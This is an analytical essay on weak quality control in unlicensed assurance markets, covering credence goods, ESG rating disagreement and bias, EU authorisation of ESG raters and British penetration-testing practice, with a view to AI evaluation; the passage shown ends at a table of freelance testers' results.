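# Quality failures in assurance professions without licensing or enforceable codes, and what they predict for AI evaluation

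## Why buyers cannot see the quality of an assessment, and what licences and codes are meant to do

Assurance is a judgement by someone other than the producer, called an assessor, on whether a claim, product or organisation meets stated criteria. Assessors include accountants who sign off a company's annual accounts, security firms that break into a bank's network at its request and report how they got in (a penetration test), and agencies that score companies on their environmental and social record. In some of these trades the law decides who may practise, and a careless practitioner can lose the right to work. In others almost anyone can open for business, and nobody can strike off an assessor for poor work. AI evaluation is a young market of this second kind. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 500 companies sell AI assurance goods or services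 in the United Kingdom, about 80 of them specialists, and describes an industry without standardised practices.

Every assessment involves an assessed party, an assessor and a relying public, such as a bank, the security firm that assesses it, and the depositors and insurers who rely on the firm's report. Sources differ on how to label the assessor's independence from the assessed party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, uses "first-party" for checks by the provider itself, "second-party" for checks by someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser, and "third-party" for checks by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. These definitions do not depend on who has a contract with whom, whereas Groves and colleagues call an assessor second-party if it has a contract with the organisation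 under assessment. An auditor whom a company picks and pays can therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition and a second party under Groves and colleagues' definition.

### Two meanings of a clean report

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a drinker can judge after opening the bottle. A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A patient who gets a filling does not know whether the tooth needed it. *Credence goods in the literature*, a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), separates three ways for the expert to exploit this: supplying less than the customer needs (undertreatment), supplying more (overtreatment), and billing for work the expert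 did not do (overcharging). A shallow security test sold as a thorough one combines undertreatment with overcharging.

Assessments fit the definition unusually well, because the product is a statement. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment that critics often raise. One auditor does almost nothing and issues a boilerplate clean opinion. Another follows every standard, works competently and also issues a clean opinion. Both sets of accounts happen to be sound, so both opinions are correct, and a reader has two nearly identical documents. The first auditor would have missed any error, but because there was none, the outcome doesn't reveal how little work was done.

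### The lemons argument

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its example of a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars on offer falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

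In his numerical version, cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners will sell any car whose quality is below the going price *p*, so the average quality on sale is *p*/2. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so they will pay at most 3/4 of *p* for a car priced at *p*. No trade therefore takes place at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

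Take invented figures for penetration tests. A rigorous test costs the tester 20,000 to carry out and is worth 30,000 to the buyer. A shallow one costs 5,000 and is worth 8,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart, and who expects either with equal chance, will pay at most

0.5 × 30,000 + 0.5 × 8,000 = 19,000.

The rigorous tester loses at least 1,000 on every job at that price and leaves the market. Buyers learn to expect shallow tests and offer no more than 8,000, which still covers the shallow tester's costs. Nobody is fooled by then, but no one can sell a rigorous test, which would have created 10,000 of value above its cost, compared with 3,000 for a shallow one.

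A larger share of rigorous testers would raise the most a buyer will pay, which reaches 20,000 when about 55 per cent of testers are rigorous. But any one of them could quietly do the shallow test at the same price and save 15,000, and the harm to buyers' trust would fall on the whole trade. Akerlof likewise observed that individual sellers in general have little reason to supply good quality, because the returns go mainly to the group whose average it raises.

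Akerlof also listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that counteract the problem. Brand names work because disappointed customers can retaliate by shopping elsewhere. That remedy is weaker for a credence good, because someone who holds a clean report from an assessor who did little work is usually not disappointed.

Laboratory experiments partly support this. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Dulleck and colleagues in which sellers, who alone knew what each buyer needed, traded over 16 rounds. The market improved considerably when sellers were liable for supplying a sufficient service, but changed little when they could bill only for what they had supplied. Letting buyers choose among competing sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but where neither rule applied, undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 per cent. Evidence from real markets is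 more mixed. Undercover visits to German car repair shops revealed less fraud where shops had more competitors nearby, while a similar study of Swiss dentists found no effect from the density of dentists.

Liability, the remedy that worked best in the laboratory, is hard to apply to assessment because a later failure is poor evidence that the work was bad. The two reviewers point out that a car can break down a month after a sound repair for an unrelated reason. Likewise, an intruder can enter a network through a security hole that opened after the test.

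### When the client prefers the shallow test

The buyer described so far wants a rigorous test but cannot recognise one. Many assurance markets have a separate problem that would remain even if buyers could see quality perfectly. Under the client-pays model, the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, while much of the benefit of rigour goes to other people.

Suppose a software company needs a test report to win a customer, and the customer will accept a report from any tester. A rigorous test costs 15,000 more to carry out than a shallow one and is more likely to find flaws that delay the sale, but either report wins the same contract. A company that can tell the two testers apart will choose the shallow one, and the rigorous tester's reputation becomes a reason not to hire it. This problem needs a different remedy from the lemons problem, in which buyers cannot tell good assessments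 from bad. Better information for buyers helps with lemons, but when the client pays the assessor, it can make matters worse by helping clients find the most lenient one, unless the public relying on the assessment gets the information too.

Some clients do want the truth. A bank that expects to bear the cost of a break-in has reason to pay testers to make a serious attempt at one. Doxey and colleagues offer evidence of this from financial auditing. They asked 17 members of audit committees, the part of a company's board that hires the auditor, to make 12 choices, each between two hypothetical audit teams. The teams' past record of correct opinions explained more of the choices than anything else, but how well a team communicated with management and the committee explained almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The sample is tiny, only about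 7 per cent of those approached took part, and the choices had no real consequences for the participants. Audit committee members are also separate from the managers whose figures the auditor checks, and an unregulated assurance market may not have that separation.

### What registration, certification, accreditation, licences and codes control

Governments and trade bodies have several tools for these problems, but people often use the tools' names loosely. Usage varies so much between US states that the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes comparing them as difficult. NCSL, the association of US state legislatures, places licensing on a continuum with market forces, inspections, registration and voluntary certification, which are less restrictive. For assessors, the useful distinctions are what each tool controls and who can hold a bad assessor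 accountable.

| Tool | What it controls | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Registration: a duty to be on a list before practising | Entry, often with no test of competence | The keeper of the register, by removing a name or pursuing people who practise unlisted |
| Certification: a statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard | Competence, when the holder is a person | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate; the holder may be free to work without it |
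| Accreditation: an outside body's formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial | Competence and impartiality of the assessing organisation | The accreditation body, by withdrawing its finding |
| Licensing: a legal bar on practising without permission | Entry, usually with a test of competence, and conduct where the licence sets conditions | The state, by refusing or withdrawing permission |
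| Enforceable code: rules of conduct with investigation and penalties behind them | Conduct | A professional body or regulator, through fines, suspension or expulsion |

The terms readers most often confuse are certification and accreditation. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, under which accreditation concerns an assessing body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. For instance, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body accredits the medical laboratories that test patients' blood, but does not test the blood itself. How much an assessor fears losing accreditation depends on who requires it. ISO/IEC note that an accreditation body's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance.

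An examination for a certificate or licence can show that a tester is able to carry out the 20,000 test, but it doesn't change the 15,000 the tester saves by not doing it. An enforceable code can offset that saving with the risk of a penalty. If someone checks one job in ten and the check reliably exposes shallow work, the penalty must exceed 150,000 to deter a tester who cares only about money. If the code has no investigators, the chance of a check is zero, and no penalty, however large, would deter that tester.

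Practitioners in AI assurance have noticed both gaps. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, nearly all of whom saw some benefit in certification or accreditation. One who had a stake in certification conceded that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that outsiders struggle to tell them apart. If clients cannot judge a credential, they face the same lemons problem with certifiers that they had with assessors. Two interviewees wanted regulators to act against certified people who break professional norms.

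A longstanding objection to licensing is that any rule that keeps people out of a trade shrinks supply and can raise prices, whether or not the remaining practitioners do better work. Kleiner's 2017 review, *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, found little sign in many fields that licensing had improved service quality, but found that it had raised prices and made it harder for workers to take jobs in other regions. The R Street Institute's *New White House report gives states a license to deregulate*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, puts the price increase at 3 to 16 per cent and cites studies of occupations from floristry to teaching that found no effect on quality.

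How far this carries over to assessors depends on why the licences failed. R Street's commentary offers two explanations. The first is that the need to keep customers already maintains quality about as well as a licence would. That is plausible for florists, whose customers can see the flowers, but much less plausible for a credence good such as an assessment, whose quality buyers cannot judge. The second is that many licensing requirements are mere formalities. Nothing about assurance prevents this, and an assessor's licence that tested only theoretical knowledge would raise prices without improving quality.

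### How to measure rigour

Rigour means how likely an assessment is to find and report what is wrong, within a scope that matters. It is hard to measure because checking whether an opinion was right requires knowing the true state of the thing assessed, and anyone who knew that beforehand would not have needed the assessment. Doxey and colleagues call this the measurability paradox. Researchers and regulators have four partial ways around it.

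It is easy to check whether assessors agree when several have judged the same object. Raters of companies' environmental and social records, for example, disagree widely, which is at least a warning. But assessors may differ because they set out to measure different things. They may also agree because they all miss the same problems, and they would agree perfectly if they all passed everything.

Planting defects tests the quality of an assessment more directly, because the experimenter knows the true state in advance and the assessor does not know it is a test. Credence-goods researchers have also tested assessors with cases that have no defect. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a study in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of whom recommended some. That design detects false alarms, but detecting missed problems requires planting a real flaw, and the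 results cover only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Assessors who suspect a trial may also work harder than usual.

A back-check is a second, independent assessment of the same object, made to test the first assessor, as researchers did with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. It covers real defects in real conditions, but it costs roughly as much as the original work and needs the same access, and the object may have changed in the meantime. If the second assessor uses the same methods, it will miss the same things. Inspectors can save money by reviewing the first assessor's files instead, but they would be measuring whether the assessor followed procedure, which may not indicate what the assessor would have found.

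The remaining measure is later failure, such as a breach after a clean test or a company having to correct accounts its auditor had approved. Doxey and colleagues prefer this measure to inspecting procedures. US inspectors have reported deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, a rate their chair called unacceptably high. Yet between August 2004 and July 2021, inspectors judged 4,412 audits deficient and uncovered only 233 cases in which the company had to restate its accounts. The researchers conclude that audit quality is higher than people generally think.

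However, their figures measure the accuracy of audited accounts, which depends on the companies' honesty and care as well as on the auditors. If 3 per cent of companies had materially wrong accounts, an auditor who signed every set of accounts without reading it would be wrong 3 per cent of the time, which is below the 5 per cent error rate that Doxey and colleagues use as a benchmark.

Judging assessments by later failures also misses any failure that nobody discovers. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates what share of corporate fraud is detected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001, and its former clients, roughly a fifth of large US public companies, had to find new auditors while journalists and short sellers scrutinised their books. The paper counts only frauds that began before the scandal, and assumes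 that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. On that assumption, the share that normal scrutiny catches is the rate at which fraud came to light in the other companies divided by the rate among the former Andersen clients. The best estimate is one third (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45 per cent). The true share is probably lower, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

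Doxey and colleagues fairly reply that the result may not hold outside that period. But listed companies have investors, regulators and trial lawyers looking for their mistakes. Where fewer people look for mistakes, a low count of later failures is even weaker evidence that the assessors did their work.

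## ESG ratings and the disagreement between raters

An ESG rating scores how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as its carbon emissions, its treatment of staff and the independence of its board. Investors use the scores to choose which companies to hold. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) date the earliest rating agency to 1983, when the customers were specialists such as faith-based investors. By 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion in assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information, and large financial data companies had bought many of the early raters. For most of that time, no regulator supervised ESG raters.

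The investors who use ESG ratings, rather than the rated companies, generally pay for them. A company therefore cannot shop around for a lenient rater, as it can under the client-pays model. If ESG ratings are still poor, the client-pays model cannot fully explain poor quality in assurance work.

To produce a rating, an agency collects indicators from company reports, public records, surveys and the press. An indicator might be whether the company has a code of conduct, or how often accidents happen. The agency scores the company on each indicator, weights the scores and adds them up. Agencies use between 38 and 282 indicators. Berg and colleagues found that simple weighted sums could reproduce between 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in each agency's ratings. Most of the judgement therefore goes into choosing, scoring and weighting the indicators.

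### Six raters and 924 companies

Berg and colleagues compared the ESG ratings that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The agencies, under their later names, were KLD, Sustainalytics, MSCI, Refinitiv and the ESG arms of Moody's and S&P Global. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies placed every company in the same relative position, and 0 would mean no relationship between their ratings. Correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation between agencies is 0.99.

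Raters agreed most on the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, followed by social matters (0.42) and governance (0.30). Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how reliable a whole group of raters is, was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions.

A fund manager who wanted to hold only the leading companies would find that ESG raters disagree about which ones those are. A company in the top tenth of Sustainalytics's list could be below average on another agency's. A 2020 draft of *Aggregate Confusion* covered 924 companies and found that only 15 were in the top fifth of all six agencies' ratings, out of a possible 184. That is still far more than chance would produce. If the ratings were unrelated, each company would have a 1 in 15,625 chance of making all six lists, and most likely none would. The ratings therefore have something in common, but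 much of each one is specific to the agency that produced it.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Suppose two raters assess a food company. They score it on each subject by how many points it is above or below the average company, then multiply each score by a weight.

| Subject | Rater A | Rater B | Gap | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | +20 × 0.2 = +4 | not assessed | 4 | Scope |
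| Labour practices | +20 × 0.5 = +10 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 | 15 | Measurement |
| Emissions | −10 × 0.3 = −3 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 | 2 | Weight |
| Total | +11 | −10 | 21 | |

Rater A places the company above average and Rater B places it below. Only Rater A includes lobbying in its rating. Rater A measures labour practices by staff turnover, which is low, while Rater B uses the number of labour court cases, which is high. They agree exactly on the company's emissions, but Rater B gives emissions more weight.

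Real ratings are not this easy to compare, so Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories of their own. For each pair of raters, they classed any difference that came from categories only one rater covered as scope. They then applied identical weights to the shared categories and classed any difference that remained between the two ratings as measurement. They classed the rest of the divergence as weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent.

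Two raters can differ widely on the same company. The 2020 draft reports that Refinitiv scored the mining company Barrick Gold half a standard deviation above the average company, while KLD scored it 1.1 standard deviations below. Differences in measurement accounted for nearly half of the gap, and differences in scope and weight for about a quarter each. Disagreement about the company's executive pay accounted for about a third of the total gap.

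The finding that weight plays a small role seems robust, but measurement's lead over scope seems less so. When the researchers used a standard list of 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60 per cent. When they used a different statistical method, based on how much each source helped to predict one rater's scores from another's, scope mattered as much as measurement. Sorting the indicators also required judgement. If the researchers had compared only identical indicators, they would have had none to compare and would have had to attribute all the divergence to scope.

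Part of the measurement gap follows a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. An agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others, even after accounting for the company's general quality and its record in each category. Each agency's overall view of a company explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories were enough to predict 75 per cent of the variation in the final ratings, so a long list of indicators may reflect far fewer independent judgements.

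The researchers did not establish the cause. One possibility is that agencies assign analysts to companies instead of to subjects, so an analyst who admires a company judges all its activities favorably. Another is that some raters make a good score impossible if the company leaves a question blank, and a company that skips one question may well skip many. Either way, an investor who averages several scores cannot count on the errors cancelling out.

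### Honest differences and plain mistakes

Credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers default, but ESG ratings have no comparable outcome. Whether tax avoidance matters more than biodiversity is a question of values, and two competent raters can answer it differently. The 44 per cent of divergence that comes from differences in scope and weight is therefore weak evidence of bad work. These differences can still mislead a buyer who does not know what a rater leaves out. For instance, only three of the six agencies looked at taxes.

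Berg and colleagues consider measurement the more serious problem because they think ratings should ultimately rest on facts that someone can establish. But their 56 per cent can include different choices of indicator as well as mistakes in recording the same one, so it is not an error rate. The two invented raters above, for example, both recorded true facts about the food company's workforce but reached opposite conclusions because they picked different facts. The researchers could not separate indicator choice from recording mistakes because most of the real agencies did not share their raw data.

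A few categories offer a clearer test of the raters' accuracy. Anyone can look up whether the same person serves as a company's chief executive and chair, yet two agencies' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. If each agency recorded a simple yes or no, and about half the companies had separate people in the two roles, the agencies disagreed about roughly one company in five. For membership of the UN Global Compact, which is publicly listed, the correlation was 0.92, or disagreement about one company in 25 on the same assumptions. The agencies may have checked on different dates, which would explain some of the disagreement. The rest is error about facts that are easy to find. Such facts make up only a small part of a rating, though, and for most of the other parts nobody has a correct answer to compare with.

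Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A plausible explanation is the way raters treat missing data. If two agencies both give a zero to any company that publishes nothing about its water use, they agree on the score without knowing how much water the company uses. Once the company publishes its figures, each agency has to decide whether they are good, and the agencies may decide differently. Disagreement can therefore grow as raters learn more, so it is a poor measure of rigour on its own.

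This finding complicates Berg and colleagues' advice that regulators harmonise what companies disclose. The two are compatible if the form of disclosure matters more than the amount. Ten more pages about a company's water policy give raters more to interpret, but a figure that every company calculates in the same way leaves them less room to differ.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) opposes harmonising the ratings themselves. It argues that a standard rating would make an imperfect measure permanent, give companies a fixed target to manipulate and remove the raters' reason to improve. It proposes instead that regulators standardise company disclosure, make raters explain their methods and encourage a common set of categories, so that investors can compare raters and switch between them.

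Their best example concerns carbon emissions, which many people regard as the one part of ESG that can be measured objectively. A small town gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant that is already at full capacity. A technology company builds a data centre nearby and outbids the town for the plant's entire output, so the town has to buy power from a coal-fired station. The company can report zero emissions, although its data centre caused the town's switch to coal. A standard rating based only on reported emissions would reward the company, while a rater free to investigate might not.

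The case for leaving raters alone also depends on whether their scores contain useful information. In *The Signal in the Noise*, researchers predicted each agency's scores from those of up to seven others, which keeps what the agencies have in common and discards the rest. With the predicted scores, the link to stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant. The researchers estimated that noise made up more than 60 per cent of a typical score. The method works only if the agencies make their mistakes independently. If several of them rely on the same flattering company report, their scores share its bias and the method does not remove it. Investment firms that use such ratings helped to fund the research.

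Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025), however, found very little evidence that ESG ratings were related to stock returns between 2001 and 2020, using ratings from seven providers and more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries. They also found little support for the idea that uncertainty about the ratings explains the absence of a link. Returns are an odd standard for judging ESG ratings, because a company might treat its workers well and earn less as a result, and a rating that recorded this accurately would predict returns badly.

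### Higher scores for a parent company's clients

How raters behave when money is at stake is more direct evidence of their quality than their disagreements are. In 2019 Moody's took over the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG rating arm of RobecoSAM. Both buyers also sell credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for. Two ESG raters that had been paid mainly by investors therefore came under owners paid by the companies being rated.

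*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) used credit-rating agencies' purchases of ESG raters as a natural experiment. It compared the ESG ratings of the agencies' credit-rating clients with those of other companies, before and after the purchases, using scores from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics as a benchmark. The data covered more than 25,000 ratings. After the purchases, clients' ESG ratings rose by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with the rater's new owner. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG record or had more long-term institutional investors, which made it more likely that someone would notice an undeserved score.

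Li and colleagues tested an innocent explanation for the higher ESG ratings, that credit analysts had shared private information about their clients and so made the ratings more accurate. They found that the ratings had instead become worse at predicting later news about the companies' ESG conduct. Both sides also gained from the higher scores, as clients issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the raters' parent companies kept more of their credit-rating business.

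The favour to clients was small compared with the ordinary disagreement between raters. At a correlation of 0.54, the gap between two agencies' standardised scores for the same company has a standard deviation of about 0.96 (the square root of 2 − 2 × 0.54), more than five times the average increase that clients received. An investor who compared two ratings of one company could not have spotted the bias, because disagreement between raters can hide a bias of this size even if most of it is honest.

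Shared ownership may also bias ratings. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that companies received higher ratings when they shared a large institutional owner with the rater. Raters without that connection scored the same companies lower, and those companies that started with high ratings often performed worse later.

Commercial ties do not always make raters more lenient. *Navigating New Waters* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the accounting firm Deloitte after it began to sell ESG ratings in China, and found no sign that Deloitte inflated the scores of its audit clients. Deloitte's ratings of those clients predicted later ESG problems better than its ratings of other companies did, and better than other agencies' ratings. A business relationship gives a rater inside knowledge as well as a motive for leniency. The knowledge seems to have outweighed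 the motive at Deloitte, but not at Moody's and S&P.

Companies can also influence their scores without any commercial tie to the rater. *ESG Ratings Management* finds that companies influenced their ratings when a rater let them engage with it during the rating process, but the better performance they reported did not predict any real change in their conduct.

### Rewritten histories

Investors cannot easily tell whether an ESG score is accurate, but they can check whether the shares of highly rated companies went up. According to *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021), this track record is a key consideration when investors choose a rater, which gives raters an incentive to make their past scores look like good predictors of returns.

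The researchers downloaded Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 twice, in September 2018 and September 2020. In April 2020, Refinitiv introduced a new scoring method and applied it to past years too. The median overall score for the same companies and years was 18 per cent lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44 per cent lower. Only 70 per cent of the top tenth was the same in both versions.

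In the original data, a company's combined environmental and social score had no relationship with its later stock returns. In the rewritten data, companies that scored one standard deviation higher later earned about 0.94 percentage points more per year. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten data would have concluded that buying highly rated companies had been profitable, although nobody could have made that profit using the scores available at the time. Companies whose shares had done well in a given year also tended to have their scores for that year raised in the rewritten data.

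*Is History Repeating Itself?* presents the incentive as a plausible cause but offers no direct evidence of intent. A change of method can move scores even if no company has changed its conduct. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* describes how MSCI's switch to industry-specific indicators after 2010 caused mechanical upgrades and downgrades. Refinitiv's new method likewise gave more weight to the inputs that mattered in each industry, and it gave companies zero instead of half marks for certain inputs they did not report. If the companies whose shares did well also happened to report more, the new scores would have followed returns without anyone intending it.

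However, Refinitiv also changed scores without announcing it. The researchers compared downloads from 9 February and 23 March 2021 and found differences in 86 per cent of the historical scores, although only 6 per cent of companies had any change in their underlying data. Most changes were small, and some may have been automatic, because Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks and correcting one company's data can shift its competitors' scores. But Refinitiv had told customers in March 2020 that it would not alter scores more than about three years old, and the altered scores went back to 2011. In January 2021 it began selling access to the original scores as an additional subscription.

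### Authorisation in the European Union

Since 2 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has generally allowed only regulated providers to issue and publish ESG ratings in the EU, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a notice from the Austrian financial regulator, FMA. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, supervises these providers directly, and the larger ones must be licensed. Existing larger raters had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026 and apply for authorisation by 2 November, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. Those that gave notice may continue to operate until ESMA decides on their applications, so ESMA has not necessarily approved the raters on its temporary list.

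Small raters face something closer to plain registration for their first three years. They qualify if they stay within at least two of three limits: a balance sheet of €5 million, turnover of €10 million and 50 employees. ESMA checks their size and then registers them. According to EU Monitor, the rules entirely exempt ratings produced only for certification or accreditation, and ratings that non-profit organisations publish free of charge for non-commercial purposes.

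ESG raters in the EU now have an enforceable code. The European Parliament's *Transparency and integrity of Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) rating activities*, a summary of the law, lists requirements for independence from political and economic influence, internal controls and a separation of business activities to prevent conflicts of interest. Raters must also disclose their methods and sources of information. Linklaters, a law firm, counts five supplementary regulations, including one in force since 19 August 2026 that sets the procedure for fines and periodic penalty payments.

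The code lets raters choose their own methods. It requires them to have written policies to ensure that they analyse the relevant information thoroughly, but according to those methods. This is broadly what Berg and colleagues recommended in *The Signal in the Noise*, and it allows defensible differences in scope and weight. Disclosure should at least let an investor find out if a rater ignores taxes.

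The rules on conflicts of interest address the kind of bias Li and colleagues found, and a proposal for the regulation cited their work. In their study, however, the conflict arose between a rater and its parent company, so separating activities will help only if it also restrains pressure within a corporate group. Factual errors are harder to address through disclosure. A rater can publish a sound method and still record the wrong person as a company's chair, and an investor would learn of the mistake only if someone checked the score against the original records.

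It is too early to tell whether authorisation has made ratings more accurate. The application deadline passed in November 2026. Any comparison will need scores from before and after ESMA's decisions, without the raters' later revisions.

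## Penetration testing from an open market to voluntary accreditation and licensing

Unlike ESG raters, who can seldom prove that a score is right, penetration testers can sometimes prove a finding beyond argument by breaking into a client's system and retrieving a file they should not have been able to reach. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on computer security, defines a penetration test in *CHECK penetration testing* as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. A failed attempt proves much less, because the tester may have given up too soon.

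A vulnerability scan is a simpler product than a penetration test. Software sends a standard set of probes to each machine and lists any response that matches a known weakness. Testers run scanners too, but then work by hand. They might combine two minor weaknesses into a serious one, or send a request that the developers didn't expect.

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared manual and automated methods on a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. Tools that read the source code found the most flaws, but testers who improvised found more severe ones. Each technique found flaws that the others missed, and the manual techniques found at least about as many flaws per hour as the automated ones. The study covered only one system, and some of its data came from students' coursework, but it suggests that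 a client who receives a scan instead of a test may miss some of the worst problems.

A penetration test has three stages. In scoping, the client and the tester agree which systems to attack, how, and for how long. A hospital that orders a test of only its online booking form will not find out whether the old server that holds its X-rays is secure.

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the rulebook for firms that test British public bodies, lists the minimum steps for the next stage, testing a network. Testers map the devices, find the channels on which each one accepts connections, identify the programs behind those channels and look for weaknesses in them. They then exploit the weaknesses and do what a real intruder would do next, such as gaining extra privileges or moving to other machines.

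Finally, the tester writes a report that lists the flaws, rates their severity and recommends repairs. Clients often pay for a second visit to check that the repairs worked.

### What British testers and their clients described

Knowles, Baron and McGarr (2016), in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, studied this market with the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. They spoke to 54 people in 46 interviews, including 32 testers and managers from 22 testing firms and 15 people on the client side. Eighteen of the 32 worked for members of CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, and ten worked for firms in CHECK, the government's scheme. The market they studied therefore already had voluntary accreditation.

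Testers complained most about competitors who sold vulnerability scans as penetration tests. One client described the reports as "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format", Nessus being a popular scanner. Even reputable firms blurred the line between the two products. Some did not exploit the weaknesses they found unless the client asked, and one judged whether an attack would work "on the balance of probability". They had good reasons, since exploiting a flaw can crash a live service, many clients disliked the idea, and short engagements left little time to check that the attack code was safe. But clients who pay for a penetration test should at least know when the tester has estimated whether an attack would work instead of trying it.

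Clients often could not tell testing firms apart, even when some had CHECK or CREST approval. One client said "it almost feels like you need to be an expert yourself" to hire a firm. The testers blamed the clients, who they said bought mainly on price. Some testers said clients were "just looking for a tick in the box" and resented any problems found. These are the two problems described earlier, buyers who can't recognise a rigorous test and buyers who don't want one, and the interviews don't show which was more common.

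Small clients were the most satisfied with the reports, while large ones, which usually had more in-house technical staff, saw the greatest variation in quality. If the reports are a credence good, one would expect the buyers least able to judge them to complain least, though small clients may also have had simpler systems that were easier to report on.

Testing firms were happy with their own reports but called other firms' reports "shocking" and "appalling". Only seven of the 32 people from testing firms said their reports analysed the root causes of flaws. Nine said theirs included a proof of concept, such as a command that a client can run to see whether a flaw is still there. A client who can check a repair has less need to buy a retest, and one person called leaving such material out a "business decision".

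The firms also had no common methodology. Sixteen of the 32 mentioned guidance from OWASP, a volunteer project on the security of web applications, and ten mentioned an open-source testing manual, but no firm followed any single method. One said it used "whatever's available". Knowles and colleagues point out that the tests may still have been adequate, since testers need to adapt to each client's system. But the variation makes it hard to compare two clean reports. Firms rated the severity of flaws on different scales, so clients struggled to track their progress from one year's test to the next.

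### Leaving the weak systems out

The study's evidence of scope narrowing comes from CHECK, the government scheme. British public bodies needed a CHECK test to use the Public Services Network, which connected them to one another. Several clients told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately kept the scope small because the scheme penalised them for any problems the testers found. Two people from CHECK firms had heard the same. All of this evidence is second-hand, and no client in the paper admitted to the practice. One client insisted that it wanted a broad scope, which can cost less than buying a compulsory test for some systems and a voluntary test for the rest.

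Suppose a council has 100 servers, and the ten oldest contain all the serious flaws. If the council leaves those ten out of the test, even a perfectly skilled and honest tester will report that the other 90 have no serious flaws. Treating councils with bad results more harshly would strengthen the incentive to leave out the old servers.

Knowles and colleagues concluded that the market's failures lay before and after the technical work, in what clients thought they were buying and what they received. The study's design partly explains this conclusion. The researchers knew that testers were hostile to standards for the technical stage, so they concentrated on the stages before and after it. They also relied on interviews, and people cannot report flaws they never noticed. They found no empirical review in the literature of how effective penetration testing was in practice, so their favourable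 view of British testers' technical ability rests largely on opinion within the trade.

### Seven freelancers and one login form

A small experiment comes closer to measuring what testers miss. For *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, the security blogger sophron built a login form with two deliberate flaws and hired seven freelancers online to test it, pretending it would soon go into use.

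Automated tools would have missed both flaws. The first involved a cookie, the token a website uses to recognise a logged-in user. The server sent an administrator's cookie to everyone, even after a wrong password, but a misspelled label stopped browsers from storing it. A tester who read the server's raw reply could add the cookie by hand and get in. The second was a password written into a database query, which the server also sent out in scrambled form.

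| Fee | Credentials the freelancer claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) | Found neither flaw |
| $30 | CEH course | Found neither flaw |
| $35 | None mentioned | Found neither flaw |
| $40 | Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), nine years' experience | Found a way in through the password flaw but misdiagnosed the cause |
| $50 | CEH and a payment security certificate | Found neither flaw |
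| $100 | More than 20 years' experience | Found neither flaw |
| $400 | OSCP, more than seven years' experience | Found the cookie flaw |

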